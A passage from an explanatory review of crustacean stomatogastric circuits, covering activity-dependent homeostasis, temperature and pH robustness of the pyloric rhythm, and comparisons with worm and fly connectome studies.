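Neurons can regain the ability to burst after they are isolated from their circuit. Turrigiano, Abbott and Marder (1994) removed STG neurons from spiny lobsters and grew them in a dish. At first, injecting current did not make the cells burst, but after about three days it did.

The experimenters then gave the cells repeated pulses of hyperpolarising current for about an hour. When the pulses stopped, steady current made the cells fire spikes continuously instead of in bursts. After another hour without pulses, they responded with bursts again. The cells' recent activity had reversibly changed their electrical properties. Activity-dependent feedback predicts this result, but the experiment does not identify the signal the cells responded to. An hour is rather short for replacing channels, so part of the effect may come from modifying channels already in the membrane.

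### Recovery after losing modulators

Experimenters usually test the whole ganglion by cutting or blocking the nerve that brings in modulators. *Quantitative Reevaluation of the Effects of Short- and Long-Term Removal* (2015) reports that temporarily blocking this nerve in the spiny lobster stopped the gastric mill rhythm and slowed the pyloric rhythm within minutes. In some other species, the pyloric rhythm is more likely to stop.

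The rhythm often returns without the modulators. Tang, Hudson and Prinz (2012), in *Reducing the maximal calcium conductance in models of the pyloric network*, describe a typical sequence in which the neurons stop firing, the rhythm returns in temporary bouts over several hours, and the neurons finally settle into a rhythm similar to the original.

*Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* (2023) reports recovery in six preparations from *C. borealis* at 12 °C. Eight hours after the experimenters cut the input, the rhythm had slowed and its phases (the relative timing of bursts within each cycle) had shifted. Both had recovered to a stable level by 24 hours. In the paper's example, the phases returned to at least 90 per cent of their original values, but the frequency returned to only about 75 per cent.

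Not every ganglion responds this way, and some laboratories have reported conflicting results. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) examined 141 preparations without modulatory input and found that about 30 per cent of the data fell outside the regular rhythm. The loss of regularity can be large. *Reliability and robustness of oscillations in some slow-fast chaotic systems* (Jaquette, Kedia and colleagues, 2023) reports a coefficient of variation in cycle length of 0.02 for one intact circuit and 0.63 for one without modulators.

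Recovery appears to involve the cells' genes. In 2000 Muriel Thoby-Brisson and John Simmers reported that the return of bursting depends on the cells making new RNA during a critical period after the input is lost. Recovered circuits also often have different conductances than before, as the calcium rule would predict.

But cutting the nerve removes both the modulators and the activity they support. *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function*, a 2023 review, describes an experiment that separated their effects. After removing the synaptic and modulatory inputs to STG neurons, the experimenters imposed artificial patterns of activity on the cells. This restored most of the correlations between channel RNAs, which is good evidence that activity itself helps maintain them.

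Modulators probably also act directly on channel production, as earlier work on correlations and neuromodulation concluded. *Ionic current correlations are ubiquitous across phyla* (2019) mentions unpublished observations that correlations between currents disappeared about two hours after modulators were gone, and argues for regulation by both activity and modulators. The pyloric rhythm's recovery is therefore evidence for feedback from activity, but it cannot show that calcium feedback is the only mechanism.

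### Which sensors are known

The link between activity and calcium is well established, and so is calcium's ability to alter gene expression. The protein CREB, for example, turns genes on in response to calcium signals. In 1999, Jorge Golowasch and his colleagues reported that activity regulates potassium currents in an identified crab neuron, apparently through calcium entering the cell.

No one has identified the molecule that compares calcium with a target in an STG neuron. O'Leary and colleagues assume one in their 2014 model and call it T. Calcium controls how fast the cell makes T, while other enzymes destroy T at a constant rate because they are working at full capacity. The two rates balance at only one calcium concentration, which becomes the target. The chemistry of a few enzymes therefore sets the target, so the cell does not need to store it. T controls how much channel RNA the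 cell makes, and the RNA controls how many channels the cell makes.

O'Leary and colleagues argue that all the channels probably share one such regulator. Suppose one regulator controls the inward channels with a calcium target of 10, and another controls the outward channels with a target of 11. Calcium cannot equal both values, so at least one regulator is always off target and keeps changing its channels. When they simulated two mismatched regulators, both conductances rose without limit.

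This argument rules out some arrangements of the model, but cells may not follow the model. In 2003, Jason MacLean and his colleagues forced neurons to make more I_A channels and concluded that the resulting rise in I_H did not depend on activity. *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis* (2019) likewise proposes that fruit fly neurons have separate feedback for particular channels, which works alongside activity-dependent feedback. Losing the potassium channel Shal triggered changes in gene expression specific to that loss.

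Precise measurements of average calcium before and after a moderate disturbance could test the 2014 model. If the regulator keeps responding until the gap between calcium and its target is zero, average calcium should return exactly to its original level. A persistent difference would count against the model.

Blocking calcium entry is less informative. Tang and colleagues found that lowering the maximal calcium conductance in pyloric models prevented recovery. But calcium currents also help produce bursts, so doing this in an animal could disrupt both the rhythm and the sensor.

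### How compensation can make matters worse

Average calcium can return to its target without restoring the neuron's behaviour. O'Leary and colleagues deleted single channels from their self-regulating model neurons and let the feedback respond.

| Model neuron | Channel deleted | Immediate effect | After compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursting | I_H | Silent | Bursts again |
| Bursting | Transient calcium | Silent | Fires steadily |
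| Steadily firing | Slow calcium | Firing rate changes slightly | Fires much as before |
| Steadily firing | Transient calcium | Fires faster | Silent |

In the last case, the feedback did more harm than deleting the channel. The neuron still fired without the channel, but its firing now brought in a different amount of calcium. The feedback silenced the cell as it returned average calcium to its target.

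A doctor or experimenter who saw only the silent neuron might conclude that it needed the missing channel to fire. *Genetic Convergence of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Epilepsy* (2026) describes a similar problem in human disorders. Compensation can partly restore average activity while creating other faults, so researchers cannot easily infer a circuit's behaviour from the original mutation.

Feedback that helps a neuron withstand one disturbance can be harmful after a different one. Crustacean neurons grow severalfold as they mature, which would upset their electrical properties if the number of channels stayed the same. In *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion*, Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary (2020) found that feedback from average calcium can compensate for this growth in a model, but that deleting particular channels can make the compensation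 fail.

Even successful compensation may restore only part of a neuron's behaviour. O'Leary and colleagues added a potassium-like leak to a model neuron that burst every 123 milliseconds. The feedback kept the neuron bursting, but its period settled at 181 milliseconds. They searched 38,400 sets of production rates and found one that kept the period at 129 milliseconds. Three of its rates were negative, so some conductances rose as others fell. This set could not have built the neuron from scratch, which suggests that animals might use one set of rates during development and another in adulthood.

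### When single-cell feedback restores a circuit

A circuit needs its cells to fire in the right order as well as in the right amount. If the pyloric neurons fired their usual bursts in the wrong order, each cell's average activity could stay the same, and feedback that used only that average would not correct the error.

O'Leary and colleagues built a model of the pyloric circuit in which each cell regulated its own channels and incoming synapses, starting from random values. Of 507 runs, 99.6 per cent produced a stable rhythm with the bursts in the right order. They then added a leak that hyperpolarised the pacemaker. This stopped the rhythm in nearly every circuit, but 93.5 per cent recovered with the leak still present. Conductances changed in all three cells, although only the pacemaker had received the leak.

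These high success rates are less surprising given that the researchers started from a working circuit, tuned the production rates by hand and then searched for rates that reliably gave the right order. The simulation shows that suitable rates exist, but not how easily evolution could find them or why they work. Cengiz Günay and Astrid Prinz had earlier found that even three calcium sensors, however they were tuned, could not distinguish some pyloric circuits in a large database from faulty ones.

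Stolting and Beer (2026), in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, investigated why feedback succeeds in some circuits and fails in others. They used a much simpler model with three units: LP, PY and a pacemaker labelled PD. Each unit's state, y_i, follows

τ_i × dy_i/dt = −y_i + Σ w_ji × σ(y_j + θ_j),

where τ_i is a time constant, w_ji is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, and θ_j is unit j's excitability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts the state into an output between 0 and 1, which represents the firing rate. Stolting and Beer counted an output above 0.5 as a burst.

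They used an evolutionary algorithm to find 100 circuits whose burst order and timing resembled those of lobsters. The feedback controlled only the excitabilities of LP and PD:

τ_θ × dθ_i/dt = B_i − (average output of unit i),

where B_i is the target and τ_θ sets how slowly the excitability changes. (The full rule allows a range of acceptable outputs instead of a single target.) For each circuit, they evolved five sets of feedback settings and tested them after shifting the two excitabilities to many different values. In 71 circuits, at least one set restored the rhythm from every starting point on a 36-point grid. In another 26, the best settings worked from only some starting points, and in three they never worked.

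The explanation depends on which circuits the feedback can reach by changing the two excitabilities. Suppose the targets are average outputs of 0.26 for LP and 0.38 for PD. If only correctly ordered circuits have both averages, the feedback cannot settle in a faulty one, because it keeps changing the excitabilities until the averages match. But LP also meets its target if its output stays at 0.26 and it never bursts. If PD meets its target too, the feedback can settle in that faulty circuit.

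Mapping these averages gave a more complete count than the evolved settings had. In 80 of the 100 circuits, some pair of averages occurred only with a pyloric rhythm, so feedback could restore the rhythm reliably. In 14, every pair of averages that occurred with a pyloric rhythm also occurred without one. In one other circuit, raising LP's excitability lowered its average output because of how the other cells responded, so the feedback pushed the circuit away from the working region. These categories cover 95 of the 100 circuits.

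When PY was also under feedback control, some setting of the feedback restored the rhythm from all 27 starting points tested in 99 of the 100 circuits, including the 14 in which two averages had not been enough. A third average can separate working circuits from faulty ones that have the same values for the other two.

One set of targets could also serve different circuits. The 80 reliably regulated circuits form 3,160 possible pairs, and in 96.7 per cent of them the same settings worked for both circuits. In a second collection, which Stolting and Beer had selected for burst order but not timing, the figure was 69.2 per cent. Animals of one species could therefore share a regulatory mechanism despite different conductances, provided their rhythms were similar enough.

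Some failures did not fit the explanation. In one circuit, the excitabilities cycled endlessly with a period of about 975 seconds and never passed through the pyloric region, although only pyloric circuits met all the targets at once. Feedback can therefore fail to reach a suitable end state even when there is no faulty one where it could settle.

The percentages apply to the model, not to crabs. Its units have no spikes, ion channels or calcium, and the simulations had no noise. Stolting and Beer also disturbed only the excitabilities that the feedback could adjust, whereas an animal may suffer damage that its feedback cannot directly reverse. But real neurons regulate many more properties, which could help them, as adding PY helped the model.

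The model may also explain the bouts that precede recovery. A circuit's changing excitabilities can pass through the pyloric region and produce a normal rhythm for a while, then leave it because the average outputs are still off target. If this happens in the ganglion, each neuron's average activity during a bout should differ from its average in the final, stable rhythm. Long recordings of recovering ganglia could test this.

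## What heat, acidity and other stresses reveal

Two crabs can have different conductances and still produce pyloric rhythms that look the same, so recordings under normal conditions may not distinguish their circuits. A stress that changes every part of the circuit at once may reveal the differences, because circuits with different parameters may fail at different points or in different ways, while those with the same parameters should fail at about the same point and in about the same way.

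Heat is well suited to this test because it affects every channel and synapse, and because crabs have to cope with it. In shallow water in summer, *Cancer borealis* can experience temperatures from 8 to 24 °C within a single day.

### Why heat is a hard test

Biologists describe the effect of temperature on a process with its Q10, the factor by which its rate changes when the temperature rises by 10 °C:

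R(T) = R_0 × Q10^((T − T_0) / 10),

where R_0 is the rate at a reference temperature, T_0. A process with a Q10 of 2 that takes 100 milliseconds at 10 °C takes 50 at 20 °C and 25 at 30 °C. If its Q10 is 3, it takes 33 milliseconds at 20 °C and 11 at 30 °C. Two processes that are equally fast at 10 °C can therefore differ more than twofold at 30 °C.

Warming changes the balance between a neuron's currents because Q10s differ between types of channel. Heat would be much less of a problem if every Q10 were the same. If every conductance and every rate in a neuron doubled, the neuron would produce nearly the same pattern at twice the speed.

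Suppose a neuron has two outward conductances, one with a Q10 of 1.5 and the other with a Q10 of 3, and stops bursting when their total exceeds 50 units. At 10 °C, neuron A has 9 units of the first and 3 of the second, and neuron B has 3 and 9.

| Temperature | Total in neuron A | Total in neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 9 + 3 = 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 |
| 20 °C | 13.5 + 9 = 22.5 | 4.5 + 27 = 31.5 |
| 30 °C | 20.3 + 27 = 47.3 | 6.8 + 81 = 87.8 |

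The neurons have the same total at 10 °C, but B stops bursting at about 25 °C and A at about 31 °C.

### A constant pattern from 7 to 23 °C

In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) warmed the stomatogastric nervous systems of seven crabs from 7 to 23 °C. The pyloric rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but the phases at which the neurons started and stopped firing hardly changed. The researchers also measured how temperature affected several of the processes that set LP's timing. The last column of the table gives the change that each Q10 implies over 16 °C.

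| Process | Q10 | Change over 16 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the rhythm | 2.32 | × 3.8 |
| Phase at which LP starts | 1.00 | none |
| Inhibitory synaptic current in LP | 2.29 | × 3.8 |
| I_A, conductance | 1.90 | × 2.8 |
| I_A, rate of activation | 3.00 | × 5.8 |
| I_A, rate of inactivation | 3.78 | × 8.4 |
| I_H, conductance | 3.13 | × 6.2 |
| I_H, rate of activation | 3.36 | × 7.0 |

Warming speeds up both the pacemaker and LP's own channels, whereas changing the pacemaker's speed at a constant temperature does not change how fast those channels work. I_A and I_H both get larger and faster with heat. Because they have opposite effects on LP's rebound, their effects on LP's phase may roughly cancel.

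The pacemaker also helps. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* describes experiments that used drugs to isolate AB and PD from the rest of the circuit. Warming made these neurons burst faster, but each burst still took up about the same share of the cycle. The inhibition LP receives therefore shortens in proportion to the period.

Inhibition lowered LP's voltage by about the same amount at every temperature, although the synaptic current that caused it grew almost fourfold with warming. LP's membrane conducted about twice as well at 23 °C as at 7 °C, which would offset only about half of that growth. Other currents must make up the difference, but the experiment did not show which.

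Simulations suggest that such stability is not automatic. Tang and colleagues took 1,270 model neurons that burst at 23.5 °C and differed only in their maximal conductances. They gave every channel's opening and closing rates a Q10 of 2 and ran the models at temperatures down to 7 °C. Only 60.5 per cent burst throughout and sped up steadily with warming, and about 41 per cent also kept each burst to a roughly constant share of the cycle. Some burst more slowly as they warmed, and others switched between bursting and steady firing. A set of conductances that works at one temperature may therefore fail at another, so a crab's varied environment probably rules out many parameter sets that would produce a normal rhythm at 11 °C.

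### Crashes above 23 °C

Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012) tested the circuit's limits in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*. They kept 32 crabs at 7, 11 or 19 °C for at least three weeks, then removed the nervous systems and warmed them in steps of 4 °C, usually up to 31 °C. The three groups behaved almost identically up to 23 °C. At higher temperatures many of the rhythms crashed, meaning they lost their normal pattern.

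The crashes differed from animal to animal. In some preparations, PD and PY kept bursting while LP fell silent. In others, PD and LP stopped and PY fired continuously. Some rhythms stopped and started again, while a few were still normal at 31 °C. One preparation missed a few spikes at 23 °C, lost LP activity for long stretches at 27 °C and stopped altogether at 31 °C.

Heat damage could also have caused such differences, so the researchers tested whether the crashes were reversible. In one preparation, the rhythm crashed at 31 °C, returned at 27 °C and crashed very similarly when they warmed the preparation to 31 °C again. The type of crash therefore seems to depend on the circuit and not simply on chance or injury. The researchers also excluded any preparation that did not produce a normal rhythm when they cooled it to 11 °C at the end of the experiment.

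The statistical evidence is less clear than the recordings. The researchers measured the relative timing of three pairs of cell types and tested whether it varied more between animals at high temperatures. It did for two pairs in the cold group and two in the warm group, but for none in the middle group.

Circuits that crash differently may still be similar, because near the limit of what a circuit can tolerate, a small difference in one conductance could determine which neuron fails first. The case for large differences still depends on direct measurements of currents and channel RNA. The crashes do show that some differences between crabs affect how the circuit responds to stress, even though those differences have little visible effect at 11 °C.

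### How one current replaces another

In *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, Alonso and Marder (2020) examined how the currents change as a circuit warms, which is hard to do in living neurons. They chose 36 versions of the three-cell pyloric model with normal rhythms at 10 °C. For each, they searched within ranges based on experiments for Q10s that kept the rhythm normal up to 25 °C, and they found several suitable sets for every circuit.

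Warming increased some currents and reduced others. In one model pacemaker, the peak sodium current more than doubled between 10 and 25 °C, while the peak transient calcium current fell by about half. The calcium current fell despite an increase in its maximal conductance, because the changing voltage activated it less strongly. The calcium-dependent potassium current, I_KCa, grew sixfold in this pacemaker and shrank slightly in another.

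Different currents could also serve the same function at different temperatures. At 10 °C, I_A carried much of the outward current that ended the last spike of a model PD burst, and I_KCa carried little. As the temperature rose, I_A's share fell smoothly and I_KCa's grew, until I_KCa dominated at 25 °C. Alonso and Marder suggest that neurons may benefit from having many similar channels because one can replace another as conditions change.

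The effect of removing a channel depends on the temperature. Deleting I_A from one model made its rhythm irregular at 10 °C, but at 25 °C the rhythm stayed almost normal, apart from irregular bursts in PY. Without I_KCa, another model kept a slower rhythm at 10 °C but fell silent at 25 °C. For most types of current, deletion affected about half of the 36 models differently at the two temperatures. An experimenter who blocked a channel at only one temperature could easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether the circuit needs it.

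These simulations show that a circuit can stay stable in this way, but a crab faces a different problem. Alonso and Marder fixed the conductances, then fitted the Q10s to them. A channel's Q10 depends largely on the structure of its protein, so crabs of one species probably have similar Q10s and need conductances that work with them. Some Q10s may vary between animals or change during life, but researchers have few measurements of this.

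### What blocking I_H showed

Schapiro and colleagues tested the role of I_H in the real circuit by warming the ganglion from 11 °C to 21 °C in steps of 2 °C, with and without caesium to block the current. The rhythm's frequency had a Q10 of about 1.75 in normal saline and about 1.35 in caesium. A rhythm of 1.2 cycles per second at 11 °C would therefore reach 2.1 at 21 °C with I_H, whereas the slower rhythm in caesium would rise only from 0.9 to 1.2. In caesium, LP also started firing at an earlier phase as the temperature rose, so the circuit needs I_H to keep its phases constant.

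Without I_H, the rhythm often slowed while the temperature was rising, then sped up once the temperature had settled. Recordings at steady temperatures would have missed this slowing. During warming, the frequency fell in about 31 per cent of cycles in caesium, compared with 8 per cent in normal saline.

To locate the cause, they added picrotoxin to remove LP's feedback to the pacemaker. The rhythm then sped up with heat about as much as it did in normal saline, but it still slowed temporarily while the temperature was rising. When the current is blocked, the temporary slowing must therefore arise in the pacemaker, while the smaller overall increase in speed depends on feedback from LP.

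Removing I_H silenced the model circuits at both 10 and 25 °C, but the crabs' rhythms continued in caesium. Caesium blocked about 93 per cent of the current at 11 °C and 78 per cent at 21 °C, so the remaining I_H may have been enough to keep the rhythms going. If it wasn't, the model circuits depend on I_H more than the crabs' circuits do.

### Modulators and heat tolerance

A circuit's tolerance of heat also depends on the neuromodulators present. The experiments on crashes had left the ganglion's modulatory input connected. When Haddad and Marder (2018) removed it in *Circuit robustness to temperature perturbation is altered by neuromodulators*, the pyloric rhythm became less stable in response to temperature changes. Proctolin and oxotremorine (a drug that acts on some acetylcholine receptors) made the rhythm more resistant to heat, while serotonin made it less resistant.

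A given set of channels and synapses therefore has no single crash temperature. Differences in modulators could also explain some of the differences between crabs, but probably not all of them, because the way circuits crashed still varied considerably when Haddad and Marder controlled which substances were present.

The gastric mill rhythm depends on modulators even more. *How crabs enjoy a hot meal*, a summary of experiments reported in *Neuromodulation to the Rescue* (2015), reports that warming the isolated ganglion by only 3 °C stopped this rhythm. The cause seemed to be a larger leak conductance in the LG neuron. Using dynamic clamp to cancel the extra leak at 13 °C restored the rhythm.

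Recordings from live crabs showed that the circuit works over a much wider range of temperatures than it does in an isolated ganglion. Extra modulatory input can restore the rhythm by compensating for the leak. *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* (2022) reports that the rhythm fails when only the STG is heated but returns when the ganglia that send it modulators are warmed too. Heating only the STG in a dish can therefore stop the rhythm at temperatures where it would continue in the live animal.

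The inward current I_MI, which many peptides activate, is probably part of the explanation. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* reports that heat stopped two living neurons, joined by artificial synapses, from firing alternately. Adding an artificial version of I_MI restored alternate firing in all four preparations.

A ganglion can also regain its heat tolerance without modulators. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* reports that when the pyloric rhythm returned after the loss of modulatory input, its phases simultaneously regained their stability against temperature changes.

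### Acidity and combined stresses

The sea is becoming more acidic as it warms, and Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) tested the two stresses together in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*. They placed ganglia in saline of normal, acid or basic pH and warmed them from 11 °C in steps of 2 °C. The rhythms' frequencies and phases showed few obvious differences across pH until the temperature neared the crash point, but the rhythms crashed at lower temperatures in both acid and basic saline than in normal saline.

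A change in pH can therefore reduce a circuit's safety margin without visibly altering its output. But the pH values in this experiment were extreme, so the result does not show how much gradual ocean acidification will lower a crab's heat tolerance.

Past stresses can have hidden effects too. Marder describes experiments in which temporary exposure to high potassium, which excites neurons, changed the ganglion for many hours. The rhythm looked normal afterwards, and the change appeared only when the experimenters stressed the ganglion again. Differences in how two circuits fail may therefore reflect their recent history as well as their lasting properties.

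### When the muscles fail first

A normal rhythm in the nerves is useful to a crab only if the stomach muscles respond. Jacquerie, DiMartino and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation of the effects of temperature on a motor system*, simultaneously recorded pyloric motor nerve activity, muscle voltage and the force of contraction. As they warmed the preparation, the nerves kept firing rhythmically and their synapses kept producing voltage changes in the muscle, but the contractions weakened and were the first to fail.

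Part of the problem was that warming made the inside of the muscle fibres more negative, which moved them further from the threshold for contraction. Warming also lowered the fibres' electrical resistance, so a given synaptic current changed the voltage less. The muscles contracted when the researchers applied a high-potassium solution, so the contractile machinery still worked.

The faster rhythm at high temperatures partly compensates for this. When the researchers stimulated the nerve of a warm muscle at the low frequency typical of a cold crab, the muscle contracted weakly. Stimulating it at the higher frequency typical of a warm crab partly restored the force. A circuit that held its pyloric frequency constant might therefore control the stomach less well.

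A potassium current may explain the change in the muscle's voltage. Jacquerie, Poghosyan and colleagues (2026), in *Temperature and pH-dependent potassium currents of muscles of the stomatogastric nervous system*, found a potassium conductance that responds to both temperature and pH. Two drugs that block many voltage-gated potassium channels had no effect on it, and the muscles contained RNA for two members of another family, the two-pore domain potassium channels. If heat opens such channels, the fibre's resistance falls and potassium leaves, making the inside more negative. But the voltage-clamp recordings came from a gastric mill muscle, so they don't show whether the same current weakens the pyloric muscles.

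Hormones may protect the muscles from heat in a living animal. *Temperature sensitivity of the pyloric neuromuscular system and its modulation by dopamine* (2013) reports that heat weakened a pyloric muscle from the spiny lobster in a dish so much that the stomach would probably have stopped moving. Yet lobsters in warm tanks digested their food as well as those in cold tanks. Dopamine, which circulates in the blood, increased the muscle's force at all temperatures and removed its sensitivity to heat. Warm crabs may therefore still be able to filter their food, even though their muscles fail in the isolated preparation. That failure still shows that researchers cannot judge the whole system's heat tolerance from the nerve rhythm alone.

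### Warmer seas and long-term adaptation

Among the crabs kept at different temperatures for at least three weeks, the cold group had a less regular rhythm at 31 °C than the other two groups. Time in warm water had raised the temperature the circuit could tolerate without changing its rhythm in the normal range. Tang and colleagues had expected the frequency to shift as well, because neurons often return their activity towards an earlier level. The pyloric rhythm runs more than twice as fast at 19 °C as at 7 °C, yet the warm group had not slowed its rhythm to compensate. The researchers suggested that the neurons might regulate the pattern of the rhythm rather than its frequency, which would be hard to reconcile with a simple calcium target that depends on firing rate.

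Changes in ocean temperature have served as a longer experiment. The Transmitter's *In hot water* describes how Mara Rue, then a graduate student in Marder's laboratory, heated one crab's ganglion to 40 °C, the limit of her equipment, without making it crash. She and Marder suspected that the crab had adapted to unusually warm water around Boston, so they reviewed about two decades of laboratory records. They published the results in 2021.

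Preparations from 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity by 31 °C. In 2012 and 2021, when a buoy off Boston recorded higher average water temperatures, the rhythms were still robust at 31 °C and continued at considerably higher temperatures. At 11 °C, the crabs from all four years looked normal. According to Marder, warm years raised the crash temperature more than keeping crabs in a warm laboratory tank for three to four weeks did.

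Individual adaptation is only one explanation for the correlation in these records. Rue points out that less resilient crabs may have died before anyone could catch them, which would raise the average crash temperature even if no crab's circuit had changed. The tank experiments show that adaptation occurs, but not how much of the difference between years it explains. Repeatedly sampling a tagged population through a warm year and counting deaths would help distinguish adaptation from the loss of less resilient crabs.

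Heat tolerance also varies between species. Wolfgang Stein of Illinois State University and his colleagues found that the Asian shore crab and the European green crab, which live in tide pools with large temperature swings, keep a steady rhythm over a wider temperature range than *C. borealis*. Crabs that had adapted to extreme temperatures in the laboratory differed less from one another in how their rhythms crashed. Stein suggests that fewer combinations of properties work when conditions are more demanding.

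How a crab's neurons adapt over weeks or months remains unknown. Marder told The Transmitter in early 2024, "I don't think anyone has the foggiest idea." The 2026 muscle experiments do not answer the question, because they concern compensation that happens as soon as the temperature changes. In DeWeerdt's *Climate neuroscience needs 'integration' and 'guided' research* (August 2026), Stein still called much of the field's work, including his own, "mostly descriptive" and said it needed to move towards prediction.

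Neurons could plausibly become more resistant to heat by changing the number of each type of channel, or by editing the RNA for a channel so that its protein responds differently to heat. Prolonged warming also activates heat shock proteins, which help cells cope with damaged proteins. But because warming affects nearly everything in the cell, researchers struggle to tell which changes protect the rhythm and which are only side effects. Alonso and Marder note that few, if any, studies have measured the Q10s of many channels in the same animal, and that there is little evidence on whether those values change with the seasons. Without such measurements, researchers can observe that a crab's circuit has become more resistant to heat after a warm year, but they cannot say which of its parts have changed.

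## Whether other mapped circuits show the same gap

The STG could be a special case. Its pacemaker bursts by itself, most of its neurons connect to many of the others, and it has more electrical synapses than most regions of a vertebrate brain. These features make its wiring diagram harder to interpret. But researchers have also mapped the nervous system of a roundworm and the brain and nerve cord of a fruit fly, and compared both maps with recordings from living animals. The worm shows much the same gap between wiring and activity as the STG. The fly offers less support for doubts about wiring diagrams, because models built from its wiring have made many correct predictions with few measured cell properties.

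### One diagram, many possible circuits

In 2013 Cornelia Bargmann, who studies the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and Eve Marder argued that any wiring diagram allows many circuit outcomes. Several routes often connect the same two neurons, and shifting the balance between them can change the output, as in the five-cell model by Gutierrez and her colleagues. Like the STG's diagram, a map made with an electron microscope omits neuromodulators and ion channels.

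The worm C. elegans has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of them in 1986. They made the map from images of thin slices of the worm, at a time when almost nobody knew what the individual neurons did. Physiologists had mapped the STG by recording from it, so their diagram already contained some information about activity.

Bargmann and Marder's main example was the worm's response to light touch. A touch on the tail makes the worm speed up, and a touch on the head makes it back away. The PLM neurons, which detect touch on the tail, make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes, PVC, is essential for the response, and it accounts for four of the synapses (two electrical and two chemical). At the head, the essential link is two electrical synapses out of 58. A researcher who looked for the most important pathway by counting synapses would have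 chosen the wrong cells. According to Bargmann and Marder, the same mismatch appeared in every worm circuit that researchers had worked out.

Martin Chalfie, who identified the touch circuit in the 1980s, calls the map "absolutely critical" in Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*. He used it and earlier research to predict which interneurons controlled forward and backward movement, then confirmed the predictions by killing those cells with a laser. The two accounts are compatible because the map narrowed PLM's possible partners to 11 classes, and experiments identified the one that mattered for the single reflex they tested. The other ten may contribute to other behaviours.

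The same wiring can also support opposite behaviours. The worm's ADL neurons respond to a pheromone. Their chemical synapses make the worm avoid it, while their electrical synapses onto a neuron called RMG promote attraction to other worms. A peptide receptor on RMG can silence the electrical route. Someone with only the wiring diagram could not tell which behaviour a given worm would show.

### How well the worm's wiring predicts its signals

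Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the wiring across the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons could be switched on with light and glowed when their calcium rose. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron and watched the others. In 113 worms they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 (6 per cent) met their strict standard for a reliable response.

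They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring, including indirect routes through other cells. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) on gene expression. One way to score such predictions is

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)².

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so its errors were larger than those from guessing the average. Pairs with large predicted responses still tended to have larger measured ones, so the wiring contained some information about the responses.

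When the researchers fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the recordings, without adding any connections, agreement improved but was still poor. Some signals do not travel through synapses. The neuron RID has few outgoing connections, all weak, yet stimulating it activated three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond. In mutant worms that could not release peptides normally, those responses shrank or disappeared. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only in this way. *C. elegans* has more than 100 neuropeptides, and *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of which neurons can use them to signal to which others. The network is dense, and several of its hubs are little-studied neurons.

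Peptides do not explain the whole mismatch either, since the wiring predicted signals only somewhat better in the mutants. The experiment itself may have contributed, because the engineered worms crawled at a fifth of normal speed or less, the researchers held them still during recording, and the simulation relied on assumed time constants. But many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse reliably failed to respond, and that finding does not depend on the simulation.

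Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, used the same recordings to sort the 188 head neurons into groups. The wiring gave 20 groups and the measured signals gave six. Only one group matched well, the neurons of the pharynx, which pumps food and has just two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. A map of the signals' effects would differ from a map of direct connections even if the wiring determined everything, because signals can cross several synapses.

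The worm's wiring becomes more useful when researchers add physiology. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) combines the wiring with cell properties estimated from whole-brain imaging and voltage clamp. The model's premotor neurons, which control the worm's direction, switched between forward and backward states much as they do in recordings. Another group fitted a simulation to the activity of some neurons and used it to predict the activity of others that they had withheld. The predictions were significantly better with the wiring than without it.

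### A fly brain with one adjustable value

The best evidence for the power of wiring comes from fruit flies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,400 neurons and treated them all as identical apart from their connections and predicted transmitters. Each neuron's voltage, v, follows

T × dv/dt = g − (v − V_rest),

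τ × dg/dt = −g,

where g is the input from other neurons, T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds. Each spike from another neuron changes g by n × W, where n is the number of synapses between the two cells, counted as negative if they are inhibitory. A neuron fires when v rises 7 millivolts above its resting value, V_rest. With W at 0.275 millivolts, one spike arriving through 100 excitatory synapses raises v by at most 4.3 millivolts, which is too little. Two such spikes at the same moment are enough.

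W was the only free parameter. The researchers took the other values from earlier work on flies and did not train the model on any task.

The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and checked whether a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts part of the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube), fired. It did in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 with shuffled connection strengths. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and compared the results with the model's predictions.

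| Prediction | Proboscis part lifted | Not lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Would lift | 10 | 1 |
| Would not lift | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 95 per cent of the types. This slightly overstates its success, because predicting "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. It found ten of the 14 types that worked, with one false alarm, which is a better measure. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent excluding this screen.

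Earlier work had suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would inhibit MN9, though not enough to overcome a strong sugar signal. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

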